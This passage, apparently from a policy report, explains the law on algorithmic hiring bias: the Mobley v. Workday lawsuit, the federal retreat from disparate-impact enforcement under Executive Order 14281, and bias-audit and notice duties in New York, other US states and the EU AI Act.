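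The applicant seldom has the data or computing resources to search for a less discriminatory model. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that the law should require companies to search for one before deployment. That seems fair, since a developer already tries many versions of a model and could record the disparity of each with little extra work. New York requires employers to publish impact ratios but not to look for a better model.

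### Mobley v. Workday

In the best-known American lawsuit about hiring software, Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the vendor Workday in 2023, alleging that its software discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026)). Mobley says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026)). Workday denies discriminating.

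Title VII and similar laws cover employers and employment agencies, and for most applicants Workday is neither. But in July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if they had delegated part of the hiring decision to it. In May 2025 the judge let an age discrimination claim against Workday proceed as a collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 or over could join.

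The case widened again in June 2026, when the judge refused to dismiss claims of disability discrimination and of violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights law did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found this argument "odd", because it would seem to expose a California company to the laws of every other state and country instead.

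These rulings decide which claims can go forward, and none of them finds that the software discriminated. A person may be rejected for 100 jobs for many reasons, so to prove discrimination the plaintiffs will need records of how the software treated other applicants. The two sides will then probably argue about whether to pool results across Workday's customers, who use its tools for different jobs and with different settings. If the agency ruling survives, it will give vendors a strong reason to test their products for each customer, which Local Law 144 does not.

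### The dispute over disparate impact

Private lawsuits matter more now because the federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told agencies to make enforcement a low priority and to review existing rules and cases. The order argues, as the Office of Legal Counsel later did, that the disparate-impact doctrine pushes employers to make decisions by race. It also objects that employers can be liable even if nobody intended to discriminate and everyone had the same opportunity, which it says stops them from hiring on merit.

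Critics reply that a president cannot repeal a statute such as Title VII, and that an employer whose test is job-related has a defence. The 1991 amendments already forbid adjusting test scores by race. Without the disparate-impact doctrine, an applicant would have to prove intent, which is especially difficult when a computer derived the hiring rule from data and nobody chose the harmful proxy.

The order's concern about incentives is most convincing where validation is expensive, because a small employer might find it cheaper to balance its numbers than to defend a good test. But some responses to a disparity raise this concern much less than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the New Haven firefighters' case, the Supreme Court objected to discarding the results after candidates had taken the exam, but said that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test that gives people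 of every race a fair opportunity. Searching for a less discriminatory model before deployment looks more like test design, although courts have not settled how far a developer may use race in choosing between models.

In response to the order, the EEOC told its staff in September 2025 to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact, leaving those applicants to sue on their own. The Justice Department then removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December, and the EEOC voted to withdraw the four-fifths rule a year later.

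That retreat may also force New York City to write its own list of racial and sex categories for Local Law 144. The law takes its current list from the workforce report that large employers had to file with the EEOC, which the EEOC has now voted to end. The city can still keep the impact ratio, because the formula is in its own rule.

### Duties in the states and the European Union

Other governments have mostly chosen notices, record-keeping or self-assessment over independent audits.

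| Law | Start date | Main duties | Independent bias audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Publish impact ratios and notify applicants | Yes, every year |
| California, civil rights regulations | October 2025 | Avoid discriminatory tools and keep records for four years | No |
| Illinois, House Bill 3773 | January 2026 | Avoid discriminatory effects and give notice | No |
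| Connecticut, Senate Bill 5 | October 2027 | Tell applicants and employees about the tool and its data | No |
| European Union, AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 | Manage risks, check data for bias, keep logs and allow human oversight | Not for hiring tools |

The Illinois law forbids AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, even if the employer did not intend it, and explicitly bans using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. An Illinois applicant can therefore bring a disparate-impact claim under state law regardless of what federal agencies do. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that employers must also disclose their use of AI, but that by June 2026 the state had postponed the rules on how to do so.

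California's regulations let courts consider whether an employer tested its tools for bias. In July, PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) described increasingly complex demands on employers in the state. Separate California privacy rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering lending, housing and health care as well as jobs, but legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect.

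The EU's AI Act covers far more decisions than New York's law. Its high-risk category includes many tools for hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing, so a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check would fall within it. The duties for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most providers will assess their own compliance, with outside bodies involved mainly for some biometric systems. Public bodies and certain private users, including lenders, must also assess a high-risk system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it.

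The act lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions when they need it to detect and correct bias. This could help European auditors, who have often lacked such data. But a provider that assesses itself will choose the measure, the sample and the acceptable gap, and the act sets no general equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

In Connecticut, an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by blaming an automated tool, but a court or the state's human rights commission may consider its efforts to test the tool for bias. Testing may therefore help an employer in a lawsuit, whereas an audit published under New York's law mainly helps the plaintiff if it shows disparities. Connecticut's approach could persuade more employers to look for disparities, though applicants may never see the results.
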